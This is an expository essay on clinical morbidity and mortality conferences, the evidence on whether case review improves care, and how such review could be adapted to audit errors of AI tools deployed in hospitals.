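# Clinical case review as a model for expert audit of deployed AI

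## What clinical case review is and how it would apply to AI

A morbidity and mortality conference is a recurring meeting at which clinicians review deaths, complications and near misses to learn from them. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist spots before the patient takes it. Surgeons and anaesthetists started these meetings in the early twentieth century, and many medical specialties now hold them routinely. The conference is the best-known form of case review, in which experts examine one event in detail rather than analyse statistics over many events.

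Clinicians increasingly use AI systems to sort patients by urgency, suggest treatments or draft notes, and lawyers and programmers use similar tools. When such a tool fails, someone has to find out why and change something. Usually two organisations can do this. The developer builds the system, and is called the vendor if it sells it. The deployer is the hospital, firm or office that uses it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposed that hospitals review AI failures much as surgeons review complications at morbidity and mortality conferences. How far this approach can go depends on what happens at those conferences and on how closely a model's errors resemble a clinician's.

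### A conference from start to finish

Departments run their morbidity and mortality meetings very differently, and de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, found no agreed best format. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's guide for surgical units, *Morbidity and Mortality Meetings* (2018), describes one version in full, and its outline is recognisable in meetings elsewhere.

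The unit agrees in advance which events qualify for review, so that the choice of cases doesn't depend on one person's discretion. Typical criteria are a death in hospital, surgery on the wrong site, an unplanned readmission within 30 days, or a return to the operating theatre. Near misses also qualify. Before the meeting, a consultant (a senior specialist) who did not treat the patient prepares the case from the notes, scans and pathology reports, and looks at the relevant literature.

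Most units meet monthly, for one to three hours, at a time when nobody has operations or clinics. The Royal College of Surgeons of England expects every consultant surgeon in the unit to come unless on leave, and wants anaesthetists, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and managers to attend too. In practice, attendance is narrower. In the 59 French conferences covered by *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, the median share of senior physicians who came to at least one meeting in the year was 80 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for nurses.

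Each case takes between 10 and 30 minutes. The presenter identifies the patient by hospital number, gives a short history, recounts the events that led to the bad outcome, analyses what contributed to it and proposes lessons. The contributing factors fall under three headings: human (a missed sign, a poor handover), system (faulty equipment, too few staff) and patient (other illnesses, sudden deterioration). The surgeon who treated the patient either goes unnamed or keeps quiet until the discussion is over, and then answers questions. Many departments do this differently. In the surgical conferences reviewed in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), the presenter was usually a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. De Vos and colleagues point out that people who were involved in a case know more about it, but may also be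 burdened by shame and guilt when they present it.

Anyone at the meeting may then dispute how the presenter sorted the factors. If the dispute persists, the group can vote, wait for more information or refer the question upwards. Once it is settled, the participants grade the care. The Royal College of Surgeons of England suggests five grades: good practice, room for improvement in clinical care, room for improvement in organisation, less than satisfactory, and insufficient data. The participants also record whether anyone could have prevented the harm, and whether the hospital now has a formal duty to tell the patient what went wrong. Before the next case begins, the chair must allocate the corrective actions, which are specific changes assigned after a review, each with an owner and a deadline. The written record gives the consensus without attributing remarks to individuals, and participants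 approve it at the start of the next meeting.

A meeting's decisions can be quite small. *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points* describes a patient who lost more than half a litre of blood after an excision in a colposcopy room, where gynaecologists examine and treat the cervix. The meeting concluded that staff did not know enough about the materials for stopping bleeding in that room. Somebody agreed to list the options, and the team chose two standard products and made sure that everyone knew where to find them. Nobody closed the case by telling the gynaecologist to be more careful next time, a conclusion that de Vos and colleagues specifically warn against.

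### From Codman's cards to a training requirement

The idea of following up every result came from Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) quotes his summary, that a hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment worked, and then ask "if not, why not?" Each patient would have an "end result card" listing the symptoms, diagnosis, treatment plan, any complications and the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would look for the reasons behind poor results.

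Codman tested the system in a small private hospital he opened in 1911. It treated 337 patients, and in 1918 he published their outcomes, 123 of which were adverse. He attributed the failures to causes including lack of skill, judgement or equipment, the patient's "unconquerable disease", and the "calamities of surgery" that no one knew how to control. Donabedian stresses that Codman never reported outcomes by themselves. When an outcome was bad, Codman judged the care that came before it, and later forms of case review also start with the outcome and then judge the care.

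His colleagues disliked it. At a public meeting in January 1915, Codman unveiled a cartoon of Boston's doctors growing rich on golden eggs from a goose with its head in the sand. Part of the audience walked out, and he soon lost his post as chair of the local society's surgical section. *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025) argues that Codman should not get credit for the conference, because he judged the cases himself and addressed his findings to the public. It identifies the first modern conference as the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, which the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935. Anaesthetists voluntarily presented their own cases to colleagues there, mostly deaths soon after surgery. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* (Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) instead traces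 the conference back to Codman's cards. The two accounts are compatible if Codman is credited with promoting the measurement and publication of results, and the Philadelphia committee with adding discussion among peers.

In 1983 the body that accredits American residency programmes, which train new doctors as specialists in hospitals, made the conference a requirement. According to Xiong and colleagues, surgical programmes must hold it weekly, while most other specialties have no set frequency. *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals* reports that France made it mandatory in 2010 for surgery, cancer care, anaesthesia and intensive care.

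For much of this history, the purpose was to train surgeons. *Forgive and Remember* (1979), by the sociologist Charles Bosk, described residents putting on a "hair shirt" and confessing their failures before the department, which then forgave them. The emphasis has since moved towards the conditions in which people work. One influence was the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes and an error reaches the patient when the holes line up. Another was *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error. *Improving surgery* (Russell, 2013) describes the surgeon as having become a "crew member" rather than the "captain".

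Russell asked whether this had gone too far. He cited an analysis of more than 9,000 operations by Peter Fabri and José Zayas-Castro, in which errors of technique were the most common kind, at 63.5 per cent, and system errors made up 2 per cent. But such shares depend a good deal on how reviewers analyse cases. De Vos and colleagues describe a paediatric surgery department that used to find almost only individual errors. After it adopted a more structured analysis, the individual share was 79 per cent.

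A single case often supports both an individual and a systemic explanation. The Nation's *Education of a Knife* recounts how the surgeon Atul Gawande, in an emergency, tried to cut an airway into a woman's windpipe, a procedure he had hardly any experience with. An anaesthetist who arrived very late managed to insert a child-size breathing tube, and the woman survived without brain damage. Gawande lists "hubris" and "hesitation" among the possible reasons. A reviewer looking for systemic causes would want to know why help took so long to arrive. Reviewers of an AI failure face the same choice of explanations, and must also consider whether the tool itself was a cause.

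### Other kinds of clinical review

Three other practices have similar aims. One is root cause analysis, a formal investigation of a single event. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes one version, the London Protocol, in which a team secures the records, interviews staff and builds a timeline, then looks for what contributed to each problem, including factors as remote as the organisation's finances. A conference has less time per case and works from a prepared summary, but many conferences borrow the investigators' tools. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020) describes one of these tools, the fishbone diagram, which sorts causes into categories like equipment and procedure.

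A confidential enquiry into deaths covers many hospitals. Britain's National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death, for example, studies the care of groups of patients and publishes national findings. Its advisers use the five grades mentioned above.

Clinical peer review judges an individual doctor's performance and can lead to discipline. Chathampally and colleagues want to keep it separate from case review, because an early focus on one person distracts reviewers from defects in the system and makes staff less willing to report.

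### What monitoring measures, and what it misses

Alongside case review, developers and deployers can use aggregate monitoring, which means tracking statistics over many of an AI system's outputs. These statistics measure performance, such as the share of patients with a dangerous infection whom the system flags. They also measure calibration, for example whether about 20 per cent of the patients assigned a 20 per cent risk turn out to have the condition. Monitoring also tracks changes in the input data, because a model trained on one population may do worse on another. A decline in performance or calibration, or a shift in the data, is a good reason to worry, but as Mui and colleagues argue, it rarely shows why a particular failure happened or what to do about it.

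In one of their constructed cases, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis comes to a new clinic. Her old records list 10 milligrams of methotrexate but not how often she takes it, and the label on her pill bottle reads "daily". Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Her doctor asks an AI system about the refill, and the system recommends 10 milligrams daily with routine monitoring.

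Suppose, for illustration, that the system handles 10,000 refill requests a month and gets 98 per cent of them right. One more error of this sort would lower the figure to 97.99 per cent. Chance alone would typically move it by more than ten times as much from month to month, so monitoring the figure would not flag the error. Even a noticeable drop would not reveal the cause. The fault might lie in the records transfer that lost the frequency, in the model's deference to a pill bottle, or in a workflow in which no pharmacist checks high-risk refills, and each needs a different fix. A measure of the model's accuracy would also count a case as a success if the recommendation was sound but a clinician misread it because of how the screen displayed it.

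Case review also has a blind spot. Reviewing the methotrexate case can show how the error happened, but monitoring is needed to measure how often such errors occur. A hospital that rebuilt its refill process around one odd event could easily make things worse. De Vos and colleagues raise the same worry about surgical conferences and suggest discussing several similar cases together.

### The proposal and where a model differs from a clinician

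Mui and colleagues offer their scheme as a complement to monitoring. A standing group with clinical, technical and patient-safety expertise would review errors and near misses involving AI, without blame, and end each review with a corrective action, a person accountable for it and a timeline. The scheme is still a proposal, applied so far only to five constructed cases. They concede that hospitals cannot simply copy the surgical conference, because AI systems have versions, change with updates, often come from vendors and are sometimes hard to reproduce.

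The first problem that model updates cause is timing. A surgeon who made a mistake in March can learn from it at the April meeting, but by then a developer may have replaced the model under review. The reviewers could then spend half an hour on a fault that no longer exists, or assume that an update has removed one that is still there.

The meeting can only order changes to what the hospital controls. The gynaecology team could restock its own treatment room. A hospital that buys an AI system can change its own procedures, add a check or stop using the tool, but usually only the vendor can decide to retrain the model. The vendor may also hold the logs and the hidden instructions that shaped the output, which would give it control over part of the evidence about its own product.

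Rerunning the case is difficult because the output may have depended on the exact wording of the request, the settings, the source data and the version of the model. Many systems also involve an element of chance, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. A clinical meeting can go ahead without the surgeon because the patient notes should contain what it needs, but ordinary notes were not designed to record a model's settings. Asking the model afterwards what it was doing does not help much, since its reply is a new output rather than a recollection. If the hospital has kept a record of everything the output depended on, reviewers can run the case again with one detail changed and see whether the error goes away, which a surgical conference cannot do.

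The difference with the widest consequences is that a model's errors can repeat across hospitals. A surgeon's misunderstanding affects that surgeon's own patients, whereas a model that mishandles an incomplete methotrexate record will tend to mishandle similar records at every hospital that runs the same version. Each hospital may see the problem once and dismiss it as an oddity. The conference developed within single departments, with local case lists and a promise of confidentiality, and neither practice helps anyone spot a pattern spread over a hundred sites. Mui and colleagues suggest that hospitals share anonymised case reports and registries. The incentive to share is stronger than it was for surgical errors, because a developer who corrects the model can correct it for all of its users.

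## Whether clinical case review improves care

Few researchers have tested whether patients do better in hospitals that hold morbidity and mortality conferences. The strongest evidence comes from maternity care, where staff use a similar process, called a death review or death audit, to examine why a mother or baby died, what could have prevented the death and what the hospital should change. Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed the research on this process in *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future*, published in 2020. It searched eight databases up to January 2019 and found only two studies that qualified, although it allowed several study designs besides randomised trials.

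Both studies were cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to adopt a practice or carry on as before. In West African hospitals, where many women and babies died, a programme that included death reviews probably reduced deaths among mothers and among babies in their first 24 hours. In French maternity units, where few babies died, a programme of conferences may have made little or no difference to deaths. Here "probably" means the evidence is of moderate certainty, and "may" means it is of low certainty. Cochrane did not average the two results because the trials differed too much, and it found no study of what reviews cost.

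Case review was not guaranteed to improve care. Reviews take staff away from other work and can be based on wrong information. Cochrane also warns that a badly run review may make health workers feel blamed and humiliated, which could make their care worse.

### The West African trial

The West African trial, QUARITE, ran in Senegal and Mali from 2007 to 2011. *Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics* (Dumont, Fournier and colleagues, 2013) reported the main results. The researchers enrolled 46 of the 49 eligible public hospitals, all of which had a working operating theatre and more than 800 deliveries a year. After collecting baseline data for a year, they assigned 23 hospitals to the two-year programme and left the other 23 to continue as usual. They then compared deaths in the year after the programme with deaths in the baseline year.

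In each programme hospital, the doctor and the midwife in charge of maternity services attended a six-day course. Three days covered emergency obstetric care, one covered how to run a death review, and two covered social and economic barriers to care and methods of teaching adults. The pair then set up a committee of doctors, midwives, nurses and administrators, which met every two or three months to review the deaths. A median of 13 people attended.

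The pair also organised between four and eight training sessions for their colleagues. The most common topics were heavy bleeding after birth and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Outside experts visited every three months to support the reviews and training, and the local leaders renewed their certificates each year.

Dumont and colleagues analysed 191,167 deliveries. The table gives the number of mothers who died in hospital per 1,000 deliveries. The odds ratio compares the change in programme hospitals with the change in control hospitals, adjusted for differences between hospitals and between patients. A ratio of 0.85 means the odds of death fell about 15 per cent further where the programme ran. The 95 per cent confidence interval, in brackets, is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data.

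| Hospitals | Programme: before, after | Control: before, after | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 2.5, 1.4 | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| District | 16.1, 9.5 | 8.8, 9.9 | 0.65 (0.55 to 0.77) |
| Regional | 18.1, 15.5 | 13.3, 10.2 | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.31) |
| All | 10.3, 6.8 | 8.1, 7.1 | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) |

The overall reduction was 15 per cent, half the 30 per cent the researchers had hoped for, and its confidence interval extends almost to no effect. The benefit was largest in district hospitals, which take complicated births from local health centres. Regional hospitals, which provide more specialised care, showed no benefit.

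The district result may overstate the programme's effect. Before the programme, mothers died almost twice as often in its district hospitals as in the control ones, and afterwards the two groups had about the same death rate. Part of the improvement could be regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary year to follow an unusually bad one. Across the whole trial, the programme hospitals also began with more women who had complications or came from outside the region, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The result from the capital hospitals is more reassuring because the two groups there started with almost the same death rate and then diverged, but it is based on only 210 deaths.

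The causes of death suggest that care improved. In programme hospitals, deaths from pre-eclampsia and eclampsia, its convulsive form, fell from 101 to 63, or from about 2.3 to 1.2 per 1,000 deliveries. In control hospitals, that rate fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Deaths from infection fell from 41 to 21 in programme hospitals, even though the number of deliveries rose, while in control hospitals they increased from 15 to 26. Doctors in programme hospitals also became more likely to perform an emergency caesarean before labour, often because of pre-eclampsia. After the reviews, hospitals most often made organisational changes, such as making services available around the clock and monitoring patients more closely. Dumont and colleagues saw no lawsuits or threats against staff as a result of the reviews.

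Newborns' odds of dying in the first 24 hours fell by about a quarter relative to the control hospitals, but stillbirths did not change. The researchers had predicted a fall in stillbirths, but afterwards they found the result unsurprising because the programme did not specifically target care during pregnancy.

In a separate analysis, *Effect of a facility-based multifaceted intervention on the quality of obstetrical care*, Pirkle, Dumont and colleagues (2013) measured the quality of care directly by scoring the records of 658 women at 32 of the hospitals. They used 26 basic criteria, such as whether staff had taken the woman's blood pressure on admission or given oxytocin, a drug that limits bleeding. The average record met 68.2 per cent of the criteria in programme hospitals and 64.5 per cent in control hospitals. After adjustment the gap was 5 percentage points, and most of it came from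 examinations on admission and monitoring after birth.

Better-equipped hospitals scored higher in both groups, but the programme's advantage was the same at all levels of resources. This suggests that reviews and training can help even in poorly resourced hospitals. However, the scores came from written records, so they may partly reflect more careful note-taking rather than better care. The researchers also took the scores only after the programme, so they had no baseline for comparison.

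QUARITE cannot show how much the death reviews contributed, because programme hospitals received them together with courses, expert visits and often new guidelines. No group received the training without the reviews. Dumont, Fournier and colleagues called the reviews the "cornerstone" of the programme in the trial's protocol, *QUARITE (quality of care, risk management and technology in obstetrics)* (2009), but they expected its parts to reinforce one another. They also cited a pooled analysis of 69 trials in which educational visits had moderate effects on what professionals did. The visits might therefore account for a good part of the gain.

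During the QUARITE trial, governments and international organisations introduced death reviews and staff training in four of the seven regional control hospitals. Deaths then fell in both the intervention and control groups of regional hospitals. The reviews and training could explain this, but so could a general improvement in maternity care. Cochrane concludes that death reviews on their own may not be enough to achieve the same results as QUARITE.

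### Trials in richer countries

The French trial, OPERA, tested morbidity and mortality conferences. Between October 2008 and November 2010, its researchers assigned 95 maternity units either to the programme or to a control group that could apply published guidelines as it wished. In programme units, a visitor first briefed obstetricians, midwives and anaesthetists on the national guidelines. The staff then held conferences on stillbirths and on newborns who had died or fallen ill. Half of these units, chosen at random, also had a clinical psychologist at the meetings, but the psychologist's presence made no difference to the results. OPERA comes closer than QUARITE to testing the conferences alone, although it cannot separate their effect from that of the briefing.

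The trial's main measure was the share of illnesses and deaths in which care had been suboptimal. This was 8.1 per cent in programme units and 10.6 per cent in control units, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for illness alone, at 7.6 against 11.5 per cent. Illness was also slightly rarer in programme units, at 7.0 cases per 1,000 births compared with 8.1. Cochrane judged that the programme probably reduced illness related to poor care. Illness related to poor care is a more subjective outcome than a count of deaths, because somebody has to decide whether the care was poor.

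OPERA was very unlikely to find a large effect on deaths, because care had been suboptimal in only about a tenth of the 2,459 cases of illness or death among 165,353 births. Even if the conferences had eliminated suboptimal care, most of those cases would still have occurred.

Another French trial, *Multifaceted intervention to decrease the rate of severe postpartum haemorrhage* (Deneux-Tharaux, Dupont and colleagues, 2010), found no effect on patients. It covered 106 maternity units and 146,781 deliveries. In about half of the units, a visiting obstetrician and midwife explained a protocol for treating heavy bleeding after birth and supplied a poster, a checklist and a box of the necessary drugs and materials. Later they met the staff once to review every severe case from a three-month period.

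Severe bleeding followed 1.64 per cent of deliveries in units with the programme and 1.65 per cent in control units, although the programme did change some behaviour. Staff in units with the programme called for senior help in 79.9 per cent of haemorrhages, compared with 71.2 per cent in control units.

Deneux-Tharaux and colleagues offer several explanations. A single review meeting may have been too little. Severe bleeding tended to decline in both groups over the year, possibly because some control units picked up the new methods from neighbouring hospitals or because taking part in a study made their staff more careful. Early treatment may also matter less than events during labour. They also suggest that it is easier to change what staff do for every patient than how they respond to an unusual emergency, for which practice drills might work better.

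A Canadian trial fits that last suggestion. MDedge's *Cesarean intervention reduces rates in low-risk pregnancies* describes a programme in Quebec, tested across 32 hospitals, in which staff audited the reasons for caesareans, received feedback and adopted best practices. The caesarean rate fell from 22.5 to 21.8 per cent (adjusted odds ratio 0.90), a small change in a decision that maternity staff make every day. Mothers and babies came to no additional harm.

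### Studies without a control group

Most of the remaining studies compare hospitals with their own past, which tends to overstate the benefit of case review. Before QUARITE, Dumont and other researchers found that maternal deaths halved by the third year of reviews at a district hospital in Senegal. Similar studies in sub-Saharan Africa reported falls of between 27 and 80 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the randomised trial.

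In QUARITE's regional hospitals, deaths per delivery fell by 14 per cent where the programme ran and by 23 per cent in the control hospitals. A before-and-after study of the programme hospitals alone could easily have misled readers into crediting the reviews for the decline.

Results also vary widely from place to place. *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes* cites a five-year South African study of 54 health facilities that began reviewing perinatal deaths (stillbirths and deaths soon after birth). Perinatal mortality fell in 30 per cent of the facilities and rose in 35 per cent. The article also cites a pooled analysis from low-resource settings that found an average reduction of 30 per cent.

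*Implementation of maternal death audits and changes in maternal health care* (Tung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the maternal deaths recorded by Cambodia's national review system in 2010 and 2017. Recorded deaths fell from 176 to 59. Among women who died of bleeding after birth, the share who had received a preventive drug rose from 73 to 96 per cent. But the government was also recruiting midwives for every health centre and paying them for births there in which both mother and baby survived.

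Population estimates imply that the system recorded about a quarter of Cambodia's maternal deaths in 2010 and a tenth in 2017, so some of the apparent fall in deaths may be a fall in reporting. One participant in the 2011 review workshop said their report would have been better if they had known someone would read it.

The evidence for surgical conferences is thinner. In *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023) looked for studies of conferences that brought together several specialties or professions involved in operations. They screened 779 records, read 47 papers in full and kept seven, none of which had a control group. In one of the seven, a hospital's rating for heart surgery rose from one star to three after it began monthly team conferences, but the conferences were part of a wider improvement project, so we can't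 tell what they added.

In another of the seven studies, a teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States introduced a structured format for its case discussions, and researchers surveyed participants before and after the change. The share of cases in which most participants judged the complication avoidable rose from 23 per cent to 54 per cent. The share of complications they traced to decisions made before the operation rose from 7 per cent to 26 per cent.

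The share of complications that surgeons judged avoidable rose from 23% to 54% under the new format, but this measures their perception and could happen without any change in harm to patients. The new format may have helped surgeons notice real opportunities for prevention that they had been missing, or it may have made them readier to call a complication avoidable once they knew how the case had ended. If surgery had become safer, the share might even have fallen, because avoidable complications would have become rarer. Samost-Williams and colleagues report that the hospital went on to make improvements aimed at prevention, but the study did not measure whether these worked.

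*Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* comes closer to measuring whether conferences lead to action. Over a year, it followed up the decisions of 59 conferences in three French university hospitals. Forty-two of the conferences produced a total of 282 improvement initiatives, such as new protocols, training or equipment. Departments carried out 76 per cent of the initiatives at least in part. They evaluated the effect of only 26 per cent, and about half of those evaluations were informal.

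People who attend morbidity and mortality conferences tend to believe that the conferences improve care. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences to quality* (Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 698 participants in 54 conferences at three hospitals. It found that 63 per cent fully agreed that their conference improved patient safety, including 68 per cent of senior doctors and 53 per cent of residents.

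People who attend a meeting and return a questionnaire about it may well think better of it than their colleagues do. Still, participants' opinions were somewhat related to what the conferences achieved. In departments that planned, completed and evaluated more initiatives, 69 per cent of participants fully agreed that the conference improved safety, compared with 60 per cent in other departments.

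### Evidence from audit and feedback

Researchers have tested a related practice, audit and feedback, far more thoroughly than case review. Someone measures how often professionals follow a recommendation, such as prescribing a particular drug to patients who need it, and reports the result to them. Unlike case review, this usually relies on figures for many patients, but both are based on the assumption that professionals will do better once they see where their work falls short.

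The latest Cochrane review on the subject, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), combined 177 studies that compared audit and feedback with a control group. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, so if 60 per cent of patients had been receiving the recommended care, about 63 per cent would receive it afterwards. In a quarter of the comparisons, there was no gain or performance got worse. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points, because some programmes did much better than the median.

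These trials support the idea that feedback changes professional behaviour, and they suggest that the change is typically a few percentage points. They share a weakness with QUARITE, because most of the programmes combined feedback with something else, usually education. A claim that a case review programme has transformed care would therefore need unusually good evidence.

### Features that go with better results

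The French study of 59 conferences compares stronger and weaker meetings in the most detail. It gave each initiative up to six points, depending on whether it had a person in charge, a timeline, full or partial completion and some evaluation of its effect, then added up the points for each conference. Conferences with higher totals were more likely to use a standard slide presentation, record the actions they decided on, send out an agenda in advance and analyse failures thoroughly. They also met for longer and more often devoted a meeting to a single theme.

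*Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* compared so many features that some would seem to matter by chance. After the study corrected for this, only the standard presentation and the record of decisions were still clearly linked to results. Even these links need some caution, because researchers can more easily find initiatives that somebody wrote down, and a conference could reach a high total with many trivial ones. The study found no clear link between attendance and results.

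Participants' opinions support a similar conclusion. In the survey by Lecoanet and colleagues, people whose conference thoroughly analysed the causes of failures had more than twice the odds of fully agreeing that it improved safety, compared with those whose conference did not examine failures. Full agreement was also more common where conferences covered fewer cases, at 70 per cent against 59 per cent where they covered more. A busy department may therefore benefit more from examining a few cases thoroughly than from rushing through many.

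The trials suggest that outside support and repetition also matter. QUARITE's hospitals had trained local leaders, regular meetings and visiting experts over two years, whereas the French haemorrhage trial had a single review meeting. The two trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence. But Cochrane also suggests that hospitals may need to combine death reviews with trained leaders, yearly recertification and quarterly visits from outside facilitators.

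OHRI, an Ottawa research institute whose members contributed to the Cochrane review, draws more specific advice from research on audit and feedback. It recommends giving individuals their own results instead of a team average, involving respected colleagues, and comparing people with the best performers. It also advises choosing measures with substantial room for improvement.

Preparing a case properly, recording decisions and following them up should be as useful for an AI error as for a surgical one. Personal feedback is less well suited to AI errors, because the clinician who used the tool may have had little influence over its output. When the fault lies in the model, the feedback has to reach the developer.

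### When failures are rare

Case review, too, probably helps more where care has more room to improve. The treatments for the main causes of death in QUARITE were already well known, but hospitals often failed to deliver them. A committee that examined a few deaths from bleeding could therefore find a remedy that would help many later patients. Where staff already deliver such treatments reliably, the remaining failures are likely to have less in common, so each correction will prevent fewer of them.

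The same proportional improvement saves fewer people when failures are rare. A 15 per cent reduction in deaths prevents 1.5 deaths per 1,000 patients if the starting rate is 10 per 1,000, but only 0.15 if it is 1 per 1,000.

Such a small benefit is hard to detect. QUARITE calculated that it needed about 38,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction from a death rate of 1.5 per cent. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, a similar trial would need roughly fifteen times as many, or more than half a million. A study in a safe hospital may therefore find no effect on deaths either because the reviews failed or because the study was too small.

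But a poor starting point doesn't guarantee a gain. QUARITE found no effect in the regional hospitals, which had the highest death rates, but did find improvement in the capital hospitals, which had the lowest. Some regional control hospitals also held reviews, which may explain part of this, but the pattern is still evidence against the simple rule that the worst hospitals benefit most. OPERA also found signs of better care in units where deaths were already rare. Care may improve in such units even when the effect on deaths is too small to detect.

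AI systems could have a lot of room for improvement or only a little. If a newly installed tool often mishandles incomplete records, reviewers may quickly find a correction that helps many patients. A mature tool that seldom causes serious harm is more like the French maternity units. A single hospital that reviewed the tool's few failures would struggle to show that patients had become safer, even if they had.

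Expert audit of AI may be easier to evaluate than clinical case review. Hospitals that run the same version of a model can encounter the same faults, so a trial that pooled their results might detect a benefit that no single hospital could.

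## Choosing which AI cases to review

A surgical unit can choose most of its cases to review by outcome, because the hospital's records show who died or needed a second operation. An AI tool's failures are often harder to see. A doctor may notice a wrong suggestion and ignore it, or follow it without harming the patient, and either way the records will not show that anything went wrong.

Hospitals can find cases to review through staff reports, screening flags, or expert checks of randomly chosen outputs. Screening flags automatically mark cases worth reviewing, for example those where a recommendation was overridden. Reports and flags find failures with less work, but hospitals need random samples to learn how common failures are.

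### Staff reports

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that the inspector general had already identified. The patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and were harmed in hospital in October 2018. The hospitals' incident reports and other surveillance systems had missed 49 per cent of the events. According to TechTarget, the hospitals had definitely captured 94 of 266 events and had investigated 17.

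Hospitals used to miss even more harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that they captured only 14 per cent. But that estimate covered only incident reports, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the later figure including other kinds of surveillance.

Carelessness explains little of the gap. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the reasons hospitals gave. Staff regarded 46 per cent of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 16 per cent did not meet the hospital's criteria for a report, which in several hospitals covered only serious injury or death, and 20 per cent were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness. Staff conceded that they should have captured 8 per cent. Urging staff to report more diligently would therefore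 catch few of the missed events unless hospitals also widened their definition of harm.

AI errors fit these definitions even less well. If a tool recommends the wrong dose and a pharmacist corrects it, nobody is harmed, so a hospital that collects reports only of serious injuries will not learn of the error. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, add that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but seldom know that an AI tool was used in their care. Clinicians may not know either, and may then leave the tool out of their report or attribute the error to something else.

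In 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that investigates patient safety problems, surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

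These are percentages of respondents, not outputs, so they don't measure how often the tools fail. A respondent who saw one wrong answer all year counts the same as one who saw fifty, and the 9 per cent amounts to about 11 people. The 35 per cent who could not say whether they had met a safety problem is a more informative figure, because most respondents had jobs that involved knowing about such problems. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. If a scribe leaves out a symptom, the doctor may not notice, and whoever reads the note later can't tell that the patient mentioned it.

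Hospitals can make AI errors easier to report. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI marker to the existing incident system, so that someone who understands the tool reads every report that might involve it. Some health systems already require this kind of expert reading. They also suggest putting a thumbs-down button next to each output. A busy nurse is more likely to press a button than fill in a form, though it gives reviewers very little information about what was wrong.

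Hospitals can also send their reports to a shared service. ECRI has run a free, confidential reporting service for medical devices since 1972 and now invites reports of AI errors, including those that staff caught in time. Its clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. However, the service depends on hospitals using it, and they have a poor record of reporting even when required. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five.

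Collecting reports takes little work compared with sorting and investigating them. Reports are also a good source of serious or puzzling cases, because a clinician has already noticed something odd and can describe it. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It may rise because the tool has got worse, because more people are using it, or because a recent training session reminded clinicians that they can file reports.

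### Screening flags, including flags from another AI

Software can flag cases without anyone having to decide that an event deserves a report. It can mark every case in which a clinician rejected the AI's recommendation, a pharmacist queried it or a patient asked for a human, and it can also apply fixed rules. A rule that marked every daily methotrexate prescription for arthritis would have caught the refill error in Mui and colleagues' constructed case with very little effort.

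But someone has to know about a danger before they can write a rule for it. Overrides are also limited, because they record only the errors a clinician noticed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes a wrong recommendation more likely to go through without an override. If the doctor in the methotrexate case had accepted the refill, the log would have looked the same as for a correct one. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would review the errors its staff had already stopped and miss the ones that reached patients.

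A second AI can read far more cases than any team of experts. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, has promised that a language model will evaluate every patient interaction. Its proposal, part of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), also includes other software meant to look for dangerous drug interactions, medication errors and advice that departs from medical guidelines, and to send urgent cases to a doctor.

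Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool fails once in every 1,000 outputs, and that a judge like this flags 90 per cent of the failures but also 5 per cent of the sound outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge would flag nine of the ten failures and about 500 sound ones. Experts who read all the flagged cases would find a failure in about one in 57, instead of one in 1,000, though most of the cases they read would still be false alarms.

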